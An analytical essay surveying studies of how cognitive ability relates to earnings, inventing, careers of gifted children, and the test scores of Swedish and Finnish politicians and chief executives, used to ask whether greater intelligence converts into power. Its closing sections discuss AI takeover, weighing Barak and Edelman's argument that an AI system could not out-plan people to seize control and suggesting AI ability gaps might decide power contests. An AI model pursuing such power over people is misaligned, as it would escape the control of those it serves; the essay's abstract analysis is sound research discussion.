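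This may be what happens in Sweden, but the evidence is indirect. Keuschnigg and colleagues assumed that luck and family advantages work this way, and other processes could produce the same curve. The University of Amsterdam (2023) was similarly cautious when it publicised the work, saying that luck "probably plays a major role". Finland and Norway also have lucky breaks and well-connected families, which is a harder problem for the theory. If cumulative advantage separates top pay from ability in Sweden, it should do so in those countries too, unless it is much stronger in Sweden. Terviö considered whether the two economies really reward ability differently at the top, but couldn't think of a mechanism.

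Another possibility is that some jobs pay well for reasons unrelated to the people in them. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, used Swedish test scores to test whether the rapid rise in finance pay reflected an influx of talent. They found no improvement in talent, either on average or at the top, and concluded that finance workers were earning rents, meaning pay above what it would take to attract equally good people. If enough of the top 1 per cent of earners work in such jobs, their scores needn't exceed those of the group below. This doesn't explain why Finnish and Norwegian banks wouldn't have the same effect.

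Differences in the data could also explain the conflict between the Finnish and Swedish results, though Terviö ruled some of them out, at least on the Finnish side. His results changed little when he left out business income, measured earnings at ages 35 to 40 instead of 35 to 45, or added men born later in the 1970s. Persistentruminator suggests that high ability pays off late in a career and that the Swedish data measure many men's earnings too early, but the main results in both countries use the same ages, so this can't easily explain the conflict.

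Other explanations remain untested. Well-paid men who own businesses may take part of their income as dividends or capital gains, which Swedish wage records would miss. Bastani and colleagues found that an extra SD of ability went with about 20 per cent more labour earnings but at least 60 per cent more capital income. If the most able of the rich receive more of their income as capital income, ranking men by wages puts them too low. Some future top earners may also not have tried very hard on the Swedish test. Swedes took it before service began, so the data include men who never served, whereas Finns took theirs after arriving.

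The unusual Swedish sample seems to me the most obvious thing to check, and it could be checked with data like those of Bastani and colleagues, who had scores for nearly 1.3 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. Until someone repeats the analysis on a group like that, the Finnish and Norwegian pattern is the better guide, since it is based on more men and holds in two countries.

### What a higher score brings

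These curves show how able high earners are. The reverse curve, which shows how much able people earn, shows little sign of levelling off. In Finland, average earnings rank rises almost linearly with test score between the 15th and 90th percentiles, and slightly faster above that. Men in the top 1 per cent of scores had wages among the top 1 per cent of all Finnish earners in 11 per cent of the years that Terviö examined. That is many times the rate for the general population, but still a small minority of years.

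If the Swedish figure of 20 per cent per SD applies at each step, a man 1 SD above average earns 1.2 times as much as an average man, and a man 2 SD above earns 1.44 times as much. The second step is slightly larger in kronor than the first, so returns are mildly convex. Part of the 20 per cent reflects upbringing. When Bastani and colleagues compared brothers, a brother who scored 1 SD higher earned about 15 per cent more.

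Much of the gain comes from getting into a better job. Among Swedish men with the same education and occupation, an extra SD of ability went with only about 3 per cent more labour earnings. This comparison is closer to that between two rivals who already hold similar posts, and it suggests that a small edge makes very little difference to their pay. It understates the effect of ability a little, because a man with a low score who has become a doctor probably has other strengths that compensate for it and also raise his pay.

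Personality is also related to earnings. The Finnish army gives recruits a questionnaire on traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead, and scores on it relate to earnings in much the same way as scores on the cognitive test. In Sweden, Bastani and colleagues used cognitive test scores together with ratings from interviews with psychologists, and found that the ratings predicted labour earnings about as well as the test did. They also cite research by Edin and co-authors, who used the same Swedish data and found that the return to such traits had risen relative to the return to cognitive ability.

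Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, found no threshold above which higher ability scores stopped helping. They were testing the popular idea that extra ability stops helping, or starts to hurt, above an IQ of about 100 or 120. They used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain, which measured ability in youth and later recorded outcomes in work, education, health and social life. For each outcome, they compared how well a straight line and a curve fitted the data. The curves explained on average only an extra 0.1 per cent of the variation, and many of the bends found in one study or survey year did not appear in another.

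This is strong evidence against a plateau across the range where most people score. It is weaker evidence about the extremes, because the top 1 per cent have little influence on a measure of fit for everyone. If they did 0.3 SD better than the straight line predicts, a curve that captured this perfectly would explain less than an extra 0.1 per cent of the variation. An advantage of that size could easily go unnoticed, and finding it requires studies made up of very high scorers.

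Ability can also have an uneven relationship with financial outcomes other than income. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, examined 5,858 British people who took eight tests at age 10 and reported their finances in their forties. Most measures of financial health moved steadily in one direction as scores rose. Debt was an exception, as both the lowest and the highest scorers owed less than those in between. This may be because the highest scorers don't need to borrow and the lowest have trouble finding lenders.

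### Inventors

The chance of becoming an inventor rises more steeply with ability than average pay does. In *Parental Education and Invention* (2023), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues linked European patent records to about 1.45 million Finns born from the 1950s to 1981. Of these, 9,844 had at least one patent, including 1.2 per cent of the men and about 0.15 per cent of the women. The researchers also had scores on a test of spatial patterns for men who had served in the army. Terviö, citing an earlier version of their work, reports that about 7 per cent of men with the highest score were inventors, compared with less than 1 per cent of those below the median.

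A sevenfold difference is far larger than any difference in average earnings, but the outcome is rare, like reaching the top 1 per cent of wages, and 93 per cent of the highest scorers never patented anything. The highest scorers also don't necessarily account for most inventions. If they were one man in 100, which is only a guess, they would make up about 6 per cent of male inventors.

Opportunity also matters a great deal. Aghion and his co-authors estimated the effect of having a parent with a master's degree from the distance between the parents' birthplaces and the nearest university when the parents were 19. New universities were opening then, partly for political reasons, so some parents happened to grow up near one. Among families whose education depended on this distance, having a parent with a master's degree raised a son's chance of becoming an inventor by about 5 percentage points,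 roughly four times the average rate for men.

Becoming an inventor also seems to depend more on ability than entering other demanding professions does. In an earlier paper by the same economists, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounted for 66 per cent of the variation that their model could explain in who became an inventor, and parental education for 16 per cent. For doctors and lawyers, parental education was the most important factor. The model may leave most of the variation in who becomes an inventor unexplained.

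### Pay as evidence about power

Earnings data roughly show how much money an edge in ability brings, and therefore how much influence it could buy. For wages the amount is modest. If each SD of ability raises wages by 20 per cent, earning 1,000 times the average would take an advantage of about 38 SD, which no one has. Some people do earn that much, so most of the gap between them and everyone else must come from something other than the ordinary return to ability, such as ownership, luck or a superstar market.

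Capital income is somewhat closer to power, since a large enough shareholding gives its owner votes and sometimes control of a company. Its stronger link with ability in Sweden is therefore relevant to the question of power. But capital income also includes interest on savings and profit from selling a house, and making 60 per cent more than a neighbour from these sources gives a man no more say over anyone else.

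The Swedish results on occupational prestige come closer still to measuring power. Keuschnigg and his co-authors studied prestigious jobs partly because the people in them "wield the greatest economic and political power". Average ability levelled off at high prestige too, though less clearly than at high wages. Linköping University gives the example of accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament, whose differences in prestige were unrelated to their test scores. Judges can send people to prison and accountants can't, but the test doesn't seem to have measured whatever put judges in that position. Prestige is only a rough stand-in for power, however, because a professor may have a lot of prestige but little power over other people.

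These data don't show what would happen if one side had an advantage that nobody else could match. The most able man in Finland competes with thousands of others who are nearly as able, under laws that none of them can change alone, and his salary depends on that competition as much as on his own ability.

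## Gifted children followed into middle age

The Finnish and Swedish armies put the top few per cent of men in a single band, so their records can't show whether the ablest of those men do better than the rest. Finding out takes a harder test and many people who score very highly on it. The psychologist Julian Stanley set out to get both when he started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The study has followed more than 5,000 able Americans, most of them from about age 12 or 13.

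*Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) explains how SMPY chose the children. On an ordinary school test the best pupils all score close to the maximum, which hides the differences between them. SMPY took pupils in the top 3 per cent on such a test and offered them the SAT, which most Americans take four or five years later. Few of these children had formally studied algebra, but their scores varied as widely as those of high-school students. The first group, from 1972 to 1974, had 2,188 children in about the top 1 per cent for their age. A later group of 501 scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal section before turning 13, which put them in the top 1 in 10,000.

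How much of the range of ability lies within the top 1 per cent depends on the scale. Lubinski and Benbow argue that it is more than a third, because IQs there run from about 137 to over 200. In *Top 1 in 10,000*, Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) extrapolated from SAT scores to estimate the ablest group's average IQ at 186. On their scale, which had an SD of 16, only about one person in 26 million would score that high, and the United States has fewer than 5 million 12-year-olds. Ranks are a safer guide. On a normal curve, the top 1 per cent averages 2.67 SD above the mean and the top 1 in 10,000 averages 3.96, so the two groups are about 1.3 SD apart.

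### Ability differences within the top 1 per cent

Brown, Wai and Chabris found no support in whole populations for the threshold hypothesis, the idea that extra intelligence stops helping above a certain level. Stewart-Williams, in *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, gives the usual level as an IQ of 120, but some academics hold a similar view about much higher scores. In 2005, 79 scientists and university administrators signed a letter to the journal *Science* saying there was little evidence that the very highest scorers had more successful scientific careers.

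Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, tested the idea on 1,975 SMPY members in the top 1 per cent by comparing the quarter with the highest mathematics scores at about age 12 with the quarter with the lowest. Twenty years later, the top quarter had significantly more doctorates in science and mathematics, more patents and more tenured posts at the 50 leading American universities. For income, they counted how many people earned at least the median for their sex, which can't reveal unusually high pay. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, describe a later analysis of more than 2,300 people, in which the top quarter was also more likely to be among the best-paid 5 per cent of Americans by their mid-thirties.

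These results are strong evidence against a threshold, but they reflect a large difference in scores rather than a small edge. The two quarters in the 2005 study averaged 620 and 455 points, a gap of almost 2 SD among children who take part in such talent searches. People who differ by a tenth of that gap would have much more similar careers.

The most prestigious outcomes also involve very few people. *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (Park, 2007) followed 2,409 SMPY members and found only 18 in tenured or tenure-track science posts at the top 50 universities. They had averaged 697 in mathematics as children, and even the lowest scorer, at 580, had done better than 60 per cent of all participants. With only 18 people, the rate at each score is very uncertain, but the larger groups in Park's data fit the same pattern. People with a science doctorate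 had averaged 642, and those who stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree in science had averaged 575.

Another possible explanation is that high scores help people get into university, and the degree then brings them success. But universities didn't choose these students by the scores they got at 12, and by the time they applied, both quarters were scoring close to the SAT's maximum. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, also compared people whose highest degrees were at the same level. Among 1,586 people, the share with a patent or scientific publication rose with the early score among those with bachelor's degrees, those with master's degrees and those with doctorates.

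SMPY itself gave these children some of their opportunities, though. Stanley wanted to help gifted children as well as study them, and high scorers could attend summer courses that covered a year of school work in three weeks. Lubinski, Webb and their co-authors found that 95 per cent of the ablest group had moved through school faster than usual in some way, and that about half had skipped a grade. According to a reader of Stewart-Williams's newsletter, the writer Erik Hoel objects that the researchers were therefore interfering in the lives they studied. The objection is fair, because SMPY measures what happens when very able children also get unusual help, and nobody has followed a similar group without that help.

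### The top 1 in 10,000

Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, traced 320 members of the ablest group to the age of about 38, partly by searching for them on Google. Of these, 142 had doctorates (including medical and law degrees) and 49 had patents. Makel et al. (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, did the same for 259 equally high scorers from a separate talent search at Duke University. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, provide a comparison with the top 1 per cent. They followed up SMPY's first two groups after four decades, surveying 1,650 members at the age of about 50.

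| | General population | Top 1 per cent | Top 1 in 10,000 (SMPY) | Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 2% | 23% | 44% | 37% |
| Patent | 1% | 8% | 15% | 9% |
| Tenure at a research university | Well below 1% | 4.1% | 7.5% | 4.3% |

The Duke group did less well on all three measures. Chance could easily explain the difference in doctorates, which is about 1.7 times its standard error. It is a less likely explanation for the difference in patents, which is 2.3 times its standard error. The Duke group's rates for patents and tenure are barely above those of the top 1 per cent, but the comparison is a little unfair, because the top 1 per cent had about ten more years to earn patents and tenure.

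Even the SMPY figures vary between reports. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) reports a doctorate rate of about 52 per cent among 380 members of the same group, rather than the 44 per cent reported elsewhere.

People with nearly the same scores also achieved very different amounts, which the test can't explain. Everyone in Kell's sample scored in the top 1 in 10,000, but seven people received more than three quarters of all the grant money, and one person was responsible for 500 of the 872 musical productions.

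### Percentages and odds

Doctorates are common enough in these groups to show how the returns to ability change as ability rises. Measured in percentage points, the returns are clearly convex. The doctorate rate rises by 21 points over the 2.67 SD from the general population to the top 1 per cent, or about 8 points per SD. It rises by another 21 points over the 1.29 SD from there to the top 1 in 10,000, or about 16 points per SD.

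Odds show something else. The odds of an outcome are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a rate of 44 per cent means odds of 0.44 / 0.56 = 0.786. The odds for the general population are 0.0204, and those for the top 1 per cent are 0.299. Each SD therefore multiplies the odds by

(0.299 / 0.0204)^(1/2.67) = 2.7

over the lower stretch, and by

(0.786 / 0.299)^(1/1.29) = 2.1

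over the upper one. With the Duke rate of 37 per cent, the upper figure falls to 1.7. With the earlier SMPY rate of 52 per cent, it is 2.7, the same as lower down.

The lower figure is also an underestimate. Most doctorates in the general population go to people of well above average ability, so someone of exactly average ability has a less than 2 per cent chance of earning one. A curve that allows for this, and multiplies the odds by the same factor for each SD of ability, fits the first two rates if that factor is about 3.6. It predicts that about 61 per cent of the top 1 in 10,000 will earn doctorates, which is higher than any of the three reported rates.

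So extra ability keeps helping at the very top, but each SD multiplies the odds by no more than it does lower down, and probably by less. The gains in percentage points grow mainly because the rate starts near zero. When each SD multiplies the odds by the same factor, the rate rises faster and faster until it reaches 50 per cent, as in the lower half of the S-shaped curve for a contest.

Comparisons with the general population have another weakness, which is that children took the SAT only if they or their parents accepted the offer. Motivated families may have been more likely to accept, and their children might have earned more doctorates anyway. Lubinski, Benbow and their 2006 co-authors give figures that help to check this. About 28 per cent of men in SMPY's first two groups earned doctorates. The rate was 30 per cent among men in the top 1 per cent of Project Talent, a survey begun in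 1960 that tested students in a national sample of high schools. Keen families therefore don't seem to have raised the men's rate much. (SMPY's figure for men is also higher than the 23 per cent in the table, and using it would make the last step in the odds smaller still.)

The women's figures show how much opportunity matters. Among women of the same rank in ability, only 5 per cent in Project Talent earned doctorates, compared with 24 per cent in SMPY, whose members were born nearly two decades later. The SMPY women's odds were six times as high, a difference equal to that made by 1.8 SD of ability if each SD multiplies the odds by 2.7. Universities and employers had become much more open to women between the two studies' generations.

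### Executives and the choice of career

Of the 1,650 people in the four-decade follow-up, about 38 (2.3 per cent) were top executives at "name brand" or Fortune 500 companies. A random group of 1,650 Americans would surely include far fewer, but nobody counts the top executives of "name brand" companies, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

The statistician Andrew Gelman was one of the children in the study. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Gelman (2015) was surprised that 15 per cent of the men in his group were chief executives, and suspected that the category included people who ran their own small businesses. He also doubted the reported incomes, which implied that the best-paid 1 per cent of the married men earned only about $400,000. That seemed too low for a group with so many doctors and executives.

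Many of the others may never have wanted to run a company. Makel and his co-authors concluded that even profoundly gifted people "primarily do what they are best at". Park found that people who were stronger in mathematics than in verbal reasoning tended towards science and patents, while those stronger in verbal reasoning tended towards the humanities and books. Neither pattern went with a higher overall level of ability.

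The choice of field can matter more than a very high score. Lubinski, Benbow and their co-authors compared the most able SMPY group with people who had been graduate students in leading science and engineering departments. By their mid-thirties, 26.6 per cent of the former graduate students had patents, compared with 14.5 per cent of the SMPY group. Among SMPY members who had qualified through mathematics, the share was 19 per cent. But almost everyone who earned more than $250,000 was in the SMPY group, and high earners often held senior corporate jobs. The number of gifted people in positions of authority therefore depends on how many sought such positions as well as how many could have got them.

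### Lifetime income in Terman's cohort

An older study followed gifted children long enough to add up their career earnings. In 1921 and 1922 the psychologist Lewis Terman searched California's schools for children with an IQ of at least 140, and found 856 boys and 672 girls. His test depended heavily on verbal ability. Luis Alvarez and William Shockley, who both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics, scored too low to be included. Researchers kept surveying the participants until 1991.

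Gensowski (2014), in *Personality, IQ, and Lifetime Earnings*, used these surveys to reconstruct the earnings of 595 men from age 18 to 75. The men earned an average of $3.39 million over that period, in 2010 dollars. Among men with similar personalities, family backgrounds and levels of education, an extra SD of IQ (only 10.9 points in this group) was associated with about $160,000 more, or just under 5 per cent. If the relation is linear, 15 points would correspond to about 6.5 per cent more.

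Personality mattered more. An SD of conscientiousness, meaning persistence and self-discipline, was worth $233,000 to men with at most a bachelor's degree and $572,000 to those with more education. An SD of extraversion was worth $267,000 and $694,000, respectively. Gensowski (2018), in *Personality, IQ, and lifetime earnings*, adds that the effects of personality were largest between 40 and 60, so studies of younger workers would miss much of them. According to The Japan Times (2018), the later version puts the average value of an SD of conscientiousness at $567,000, or 16.7 per cent of lifetime earnings.

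The effect of IQ is much less certain. It was statistically significant when Gensowski combined the men, but not within either education group. The estimate also leaves out any extra income from staying in education longer, which cleverer men tended to do. It falls between the two Swedish estimates, which were about 20 per cent per SD among all men and about 3 per cent among men with the same education and occupation. Gensowski capped the very highest earnings so that a few extreme incomes wouldn't determine the results. This makes the averages more reliable but would hide any superstar effect.

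A gain of 5 or 6 per cent in lifetime income looks tiny next to a near doubling of the patent rate, partly because a small edge can multiply the rate of a rare outcome while barely raising an average. Suppose that getting a patent takes a combination of ability, effort and luck that only one person in 100 has, 2.33 SD above the mean. If a group's average on that combination rises by only 0.4 SD, its share of patent holders rises from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent. The typical member has moved very little, and more than 97 per cent still have no patent.

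The gains also depended on what society allowed people to do with their ability. Among Terman's women with at least a master's degree, an extra standard deviation of IQ was associated with no clear change in their own lifetime earnings and about $475,000 less in lifetime family earnings. Highly educated women with very high IQs were less likely to marry, and husbands earned most of the money in these families.

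### Influence without control

A Nature feature on SMPY (2016) said that the precociously gifted greatly outweigh the rest of society in their influence. As with Finland's inventors, that is true per person but not in total. At the rates in the table above, the top 1 per cent make up only about 8 per cent of patent holders and hold between 11 and 12 per cent of doctorates. The feature also describes influence over science, technology and culture, and an inventor can change how millions of people live without having any authority over them.

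Some people in these studies gained some authority. Kell and his co-authors list a deputy assistant to the president of the United States, who advised on national policy, and the associate director of a hospital's organ-transplant centre. The Duke group included a deputy director in a federal agency and a lawyer who had argued more than ten cases before the Supreme Court. All of them worked within limits that others set. The president could dismiss the adviser, for example, and the judges decided the lawyer's cases. The only military job on Kell's list is gunnery sergeant in the Marine Corps, and nobody on the list held elected office.

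The absence of elected politicians from Kell's sample of 320 is very weak evidence that intelligence doesn't help people win power. The United States has 535 members of Congress, about one for every 440,000 adults. Even if people in the top 1 in 10,000 were a hundred times as likely as other adults to be elected, a sample of that size would contain 0.07 members of Congress on average, and would have a 93 per cent chance of containing none. The participants were also only about 38 years old, which is young for high office. To learn whether politicians are unusually able, researchers have to start with politicians and look up their scores.

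## Test scores of politicians and chief executives

Researchers in Sweden and Finland can do this with the army test scores. In 2017 the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and several co-authors published the scores of Swedish politicians alongside those of men in other demanding jobs. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* reproduces some of the averages.

| Occupation (Swedish men) | Average score, 1 to 9 | SD above the mean | Earnings per year, kronor |
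|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

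Holding one of these jobs is a more direct measure of power than high pay or prestige. A member of parliament has one of 349 votes on laws that bind everyone in Sweden, and the head of a large firm can close a factory even if its workers object. Yet an average of +0.7 SD corresponds to an IQ of only about 110, which roughly one man in four exceeds. Doctors score half an SD higher than members of parliament. They also outscore the heads of large firms, who earn three times as much. Chief executives' scores do rise with the size of the firm, from +0.4 SD in the smallest to +0.85 SD in the largest.

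Swedish parties largely decide which of their candidates get seats, so the scores might reflect the judgement of party officials more than that of voters. Finland is a useful comparison because Finns vote for a single named candidate and most parties list candidates alphabetically. *Personality Traits and Cognitive Ability in Political Selection* (Jokela, Meriläinen and colleagues) matched army test scores to candidates in municipal elections between 1996 and 2017. Losing candidates scored higher than the general population, and winners scored higher still. Local politicians scored about the same as men with a university degree.

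Members of the national parliament scored only slightly higher than local politicians on the cognitive tests, but far higher on the personality tests. When Jokela and his co-authors compared all ten traits at once, the best predictors of standing for election were the wish to lead and dutifulness, meaning how closely a person follows social norms. Energy and dutifulness mattered most for winning. Arithmetic skill also helped, more than verbal skill did.

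To test whether abler politicians govern better, Jokela and his co-authors looked at close races between candidates of the same party, where the winner is close to random. Councils that happened to gain members with a stronger wish to lead later had healthier finances. The estimates for cognitive ability pointed in the same direction but were too uncertain to rule out chance.

### Chief executives and their mix of traits

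*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2017) used army records for 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The records included each man's cognitive test score, his height and a rating from a psychologist who had interviewed him at 18. The psychologists looked for persistence, emotional stability, an outgoing character and a willingness to take responsibility.

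The typical head of a large company (one with assets of more than 10 billion kronor, about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83 per cent of men on the cognitive test and 92 per cent in the interview, and was taller than 74 per cent. Adams and her co-authors combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The interview rating got 58 per cent of the weight, cognitive ability 31 per cent and height 12 per cent, so a centimetre of height counted as much as about 0.9 IQ points. On this combined measure, the typical head of a large company was in the top 5 per cent of men.

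The top 5 per cent contained more than 60,000 men, and about 18,000 of those with known occupations were in management. Some 3,610 of these managers ran smaller companies. That was about 25 times the number of large-company heads, which implies that only about 145 men ran large companies. Some of the others may not have wanted the top job, but Adams and colleagues doubt that so many career managers would have turned it down. They suggest that experience, connections and a lucky start also matter.

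Chief executives with higher scores earned more, and each extra SD went with about the same percentage rise in pay, so returns in kronor are again slightly convex. Adams and her co-authors also split the highest cognitive scores into groups of about 1 per cent of the population each. Among heads of companies of similar size, they found no level at which extra ability stopped helping. This is evidence against Warne's (2026) argument in *What IQ Do Most CEOs Have?* that returns to executives diminish above an IQ of about 115.

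The line is nearly straight, but individual executives are scattered widely around it. The three traits together explain only about 9 per cent of the variation in chief executives' pay. Heads of large companies earn about 12 times as much as other men, and still earn 9.7 times as much after adjustment for the three traits. Most of the gap seems to come from the size of the company, as in the assignment models of executive pay.

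Some men also reach the top without competing for the job. Founders and heirs who run their family's company score about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than heads of companies that no family controls. An heir has as much authority over employees as an outsider would, and probably more job security, since his relatives own the shares.

American estimates are higher. Adams and her co-authors quote Jonathan Wai's calculation that 38.6 per cent of Fortune 500 chief executives attended colleges whose test scores probably put them in the top 1 per cent of ability. In Sweden, only 17 per cent of large-company heads were in the top 4 per cent. Part of the difference could be real, because Fortune 500 companies are larger. But the American method scores each person by the average at their college. *Using Standardized Test Scores to Include General Cognitive Ability in Education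 Research*, which uses the same method, says that colleges admit some people with below-average scores because they are athletes, have political connections or are the children of former students. It adds that some very able people can't afford a famous college, and treats the two errors as likely to cancel out. They may not cancel out among chief executives, since family connections could help someone both to get into Harvard and to run a company. The Swedish scores are more reliable because each man took the test himself.

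Higher scores seem to have little effect on how executives run their companies. Adams and her co-authors studied men who had headed more than one company, which let them separate each man's own habits from the features of the firms he ran. Men with higher cognitive scores tended to borrow more and buy more companies, but the traits studied explained at most 3 per cent of the differences in management style. They found no sign that men with higher scores earned better returns for their companies.

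Warne's *CEO IQ and earnings quality in private firms* (2025) used Finnish army scores and found that firms with higher-scoring chief executives reported earnings that better predicted their future cash flow, especially where credit risk was high. Kaiser's *CEO IQ and Accounting Conservatism in Private Firms* (2026) found that Swedish firms with higher-scoring chief executives kept more conservative accounts, which generally means recognising likely losses sooner than likely gains. More informative accounts may help a firm borrow, but that is a much smaller advantage than dominating its competitors.

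### Whether a leader can be too clever

In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that people may be less willing to follow someone much cleverer than they are. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) explains the theory as four models, each adding an assumption to the one before.

In the first model, people accept as leader anyone who solves problems better than they do. Someone of average ability can lead half the group, someone 1 SD above average can lead 84 per cent, and someone 2 SD above can lead 98 per cent. Returns are concave but never negative. The second model adds that people can't follow the reasoning of anyone more than about 1 SD above them. The third adds rivals, because anyone cleverer than the leader can expose the leader's mistakes. If *z* is the leader's ability in SDs above the group's average,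 and Φ(*z*) is the share of the group below that level, then

influence = [Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z* − 1)] − [1 − Φ(*z*)].

The first bracket is the share of people who are less able than the leader but can still follow the argument, and the second is the share who are more able than the leader. Influence is greatest when *z* = ½ + ln 2 = 1.19, or about 18 IQ points above the group's average. The fourth model allows for differences between groups, so the best IQ for leading a parliament is higher than for leading a street gang.

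Antonakis and his co-authors tested the theory on 379 middle managers, most of them at seven multinational companies. They assumed that the managers' subordinates had an average IQ of about 106, and so predicted that leadership ratings would peak for managers with an IQ of 124. When 2,905 subordinates, colleagues and superiors rated the managers' leadership, the ratings rose with the managers' IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The difference between 120 and 124 was small enough to be due to chance.

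The peak is less certain than it looks, because only 171 of the managers had taken the IQ test. Their scores were roughly normally distributed with an average of about 111, so about 38 would have scored above the peak, and perhaps a dozen above 128. The statistical model also fitted a parabola, which must fall after its peak, so it could have shown a decline even if ratings had only levelled off above 120.

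The ratings also measure how leaders seem to the people around them, not what they achieve. Antonakis and colleagues warn against reading the result as evidence that high intelligence doesn't matter for leaders, and expect the peak to be much higher for chief executives. They cite Simonton's research on American presidents, in which estimates of intelligence correlated at 0.55 with historians' ratings of performance. That correlation may be too high, because anyone estimating a past president's intelligence already knows how the presidency went. But the psychologist Cecil Gibb suggested in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", and the brightest presidents did win their elections by the narrowest margins.

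If Simonton is right, a very large advantage in ability could make it harder to win power that depends on other people's approval. But the theory assumes that leaders don't simplify their messages. Antonakis and his co-authors accept that if a leader could simplify a message without losing the respect of cleverer listeners, the first model would apply and extra ability would never hurt. Chatbots already rewrite explanations for children on request, so a limit set by listeners' comprehension may not apply to AI systems.

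### What leaders' scores imply about the value of intelligence

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the Swedish scores to argue that an AI system is unlikely to take control of the world by out-planning people. They think extra thinking ability is most useful for work that others can check when it is finished, such as a bridge design or a computer program. Leaders have to choose strategies whose results take years to appear. Over such long periods the world becomes chaotic, so even a much better mind can't predict events more accurately than someone using simple rules of thumb.

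Leaders, who have long-range responsibilities, score lower than doctors and economists, which fits this view. Barak and Edelman infer that societies and firms don't pick their leaders for outstanding intellect. Because chief executives can also hire people cleverer than themselves, Barak and Edelman think the relevant contest is between an AI system with its own long-term plans and people who employ AI engineers and advisers. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI staff competing against one run entirely by AI, and see no strong reason to expect the AI-run firm to win.

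A stricter version of their inference is that if information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in intellect. In fact, fewer than a fifth of the heads of large Swedish companies are even in the top 5 per cent. But this test would be fair only if intellect alone decided who leads. If other things matter too, leaders, like high earners, can be only moderately able even if extra ability always helps.

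Suppose that one man in 1,000 reaches a post such as head of a large firm. The selection intensity is then 3.37. By the selection formula, an average ability of +0.85 SD implies a correlation of

0.85 / 3.37 = 0.25

between ability and whatever decides who gets the post. That is the correlation each trait would have if the choice depended on 16 unrelated traits, all equally important. The men selected would average only 0.84 SD above the mean on each trait, even though a higher score on any of them would always improve a man's chances. Luck, ambition or the right parents could replace some of the 16 traits without changing the arithmetic.

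If everything follows normal curves, a correlation of 0.25 gives these chances of reaching the post:

| Cognitive ability | Chance of reaching the post | Compared with an average man |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.7 in 1,000 | 1 |
| +1 SD | 1.7 in 1,000 | 2.4 times |
| +2 SD | 3.7 in 1,000 | 5.3 times |
| +3 SD | 7.8 in 1,000 | 11 times |

Each additional standard deviation (SD) of cognitive ability more than doubles a man's chance of getting the post, but fewer than one in 100 men at +3 SD get it. Men in the top 0.1 per cent of ability would fill only about 1 per cent of these posts, though that is ten times their share. An edge of a tenth of an SD would raise an average man's chance by about 9 per cent, from 0.71 to 0.77 in 1,000.

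The real scores follow a similar pattern. From the figures that Adams and her co-authors give, heads of large companies are 2.4 times as likely as men in general to score in the seventh of the test's nine bands, about 2.6 times as likely to score in the eighth, and more than four times as likely to score in the ninth. The chance of running a large company therefore keeps rising to the top of the scale. The illustration doesn't depend much on the figure of one in 1,000. If there were about 145 heads of large companies among 1.3 million men, or one in 9,000, the selection intensity would be 3.93. Their typical cognitive score of +0.95 SD would imply a correlation of 0.24. For all three traits combined, the correlation would be 0.42.

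Leaders' moderate scores support Barak and Edelman's claim that intelligence is a small part of what decides who leads, but they don't show that intelligence stops being useful to people who want power. A correlation of 0.25 leaves 94 per cent of the variation to other things, and someone 1 SD behind a rival in ability can make up for it by being a quarter of an SD ahead on everything else combined.

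The selection formula also strengthens Barak and Edelman's comparison with doctors. Adams and her co-authors counted more than 9,000 doctors in their data, or about 0.7 per cent of the men, which makes the selection intensity about 2.8. The doctors' average of +1.2 SD implies a correlation of 0.43. Only about one Swedish adult in 20,000 is a member of parliament, so the selection intensity for parliament is about 4.1 and the correlation is only 0.17. Ability therefore seems to matter far more for becoming a doctor than for entering parliament, and the raw averages understate the difference.

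However, the comparison reflects how people are selected and doesn't measure how much ability helps them once they have the job. Medical schools select students largely by grades, which are closely related to test scores, while parties and voters have never seen a candidate's army results. If voters undervalue intelligence, an unusually able politician could be very effective in office despite having struggled to get elected. The evidence on job performance is too mixed to settle how much ability helps. The abler Swedish executives did no better for their companies, but the presidents whom historians consider brighter also get higher ratings for their work.

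### Why the human range may be a poor guide

The correlation may be only 0.25 partly because of range restriction. If men's abilities were twice as spread out, but an IQ point helped just as much and everything else stayed the same, the correlation would rise to 0.46. If AI systems differed from people, or from one another, by much more than people differ among themselves, ability could decide many more of the contests between them.

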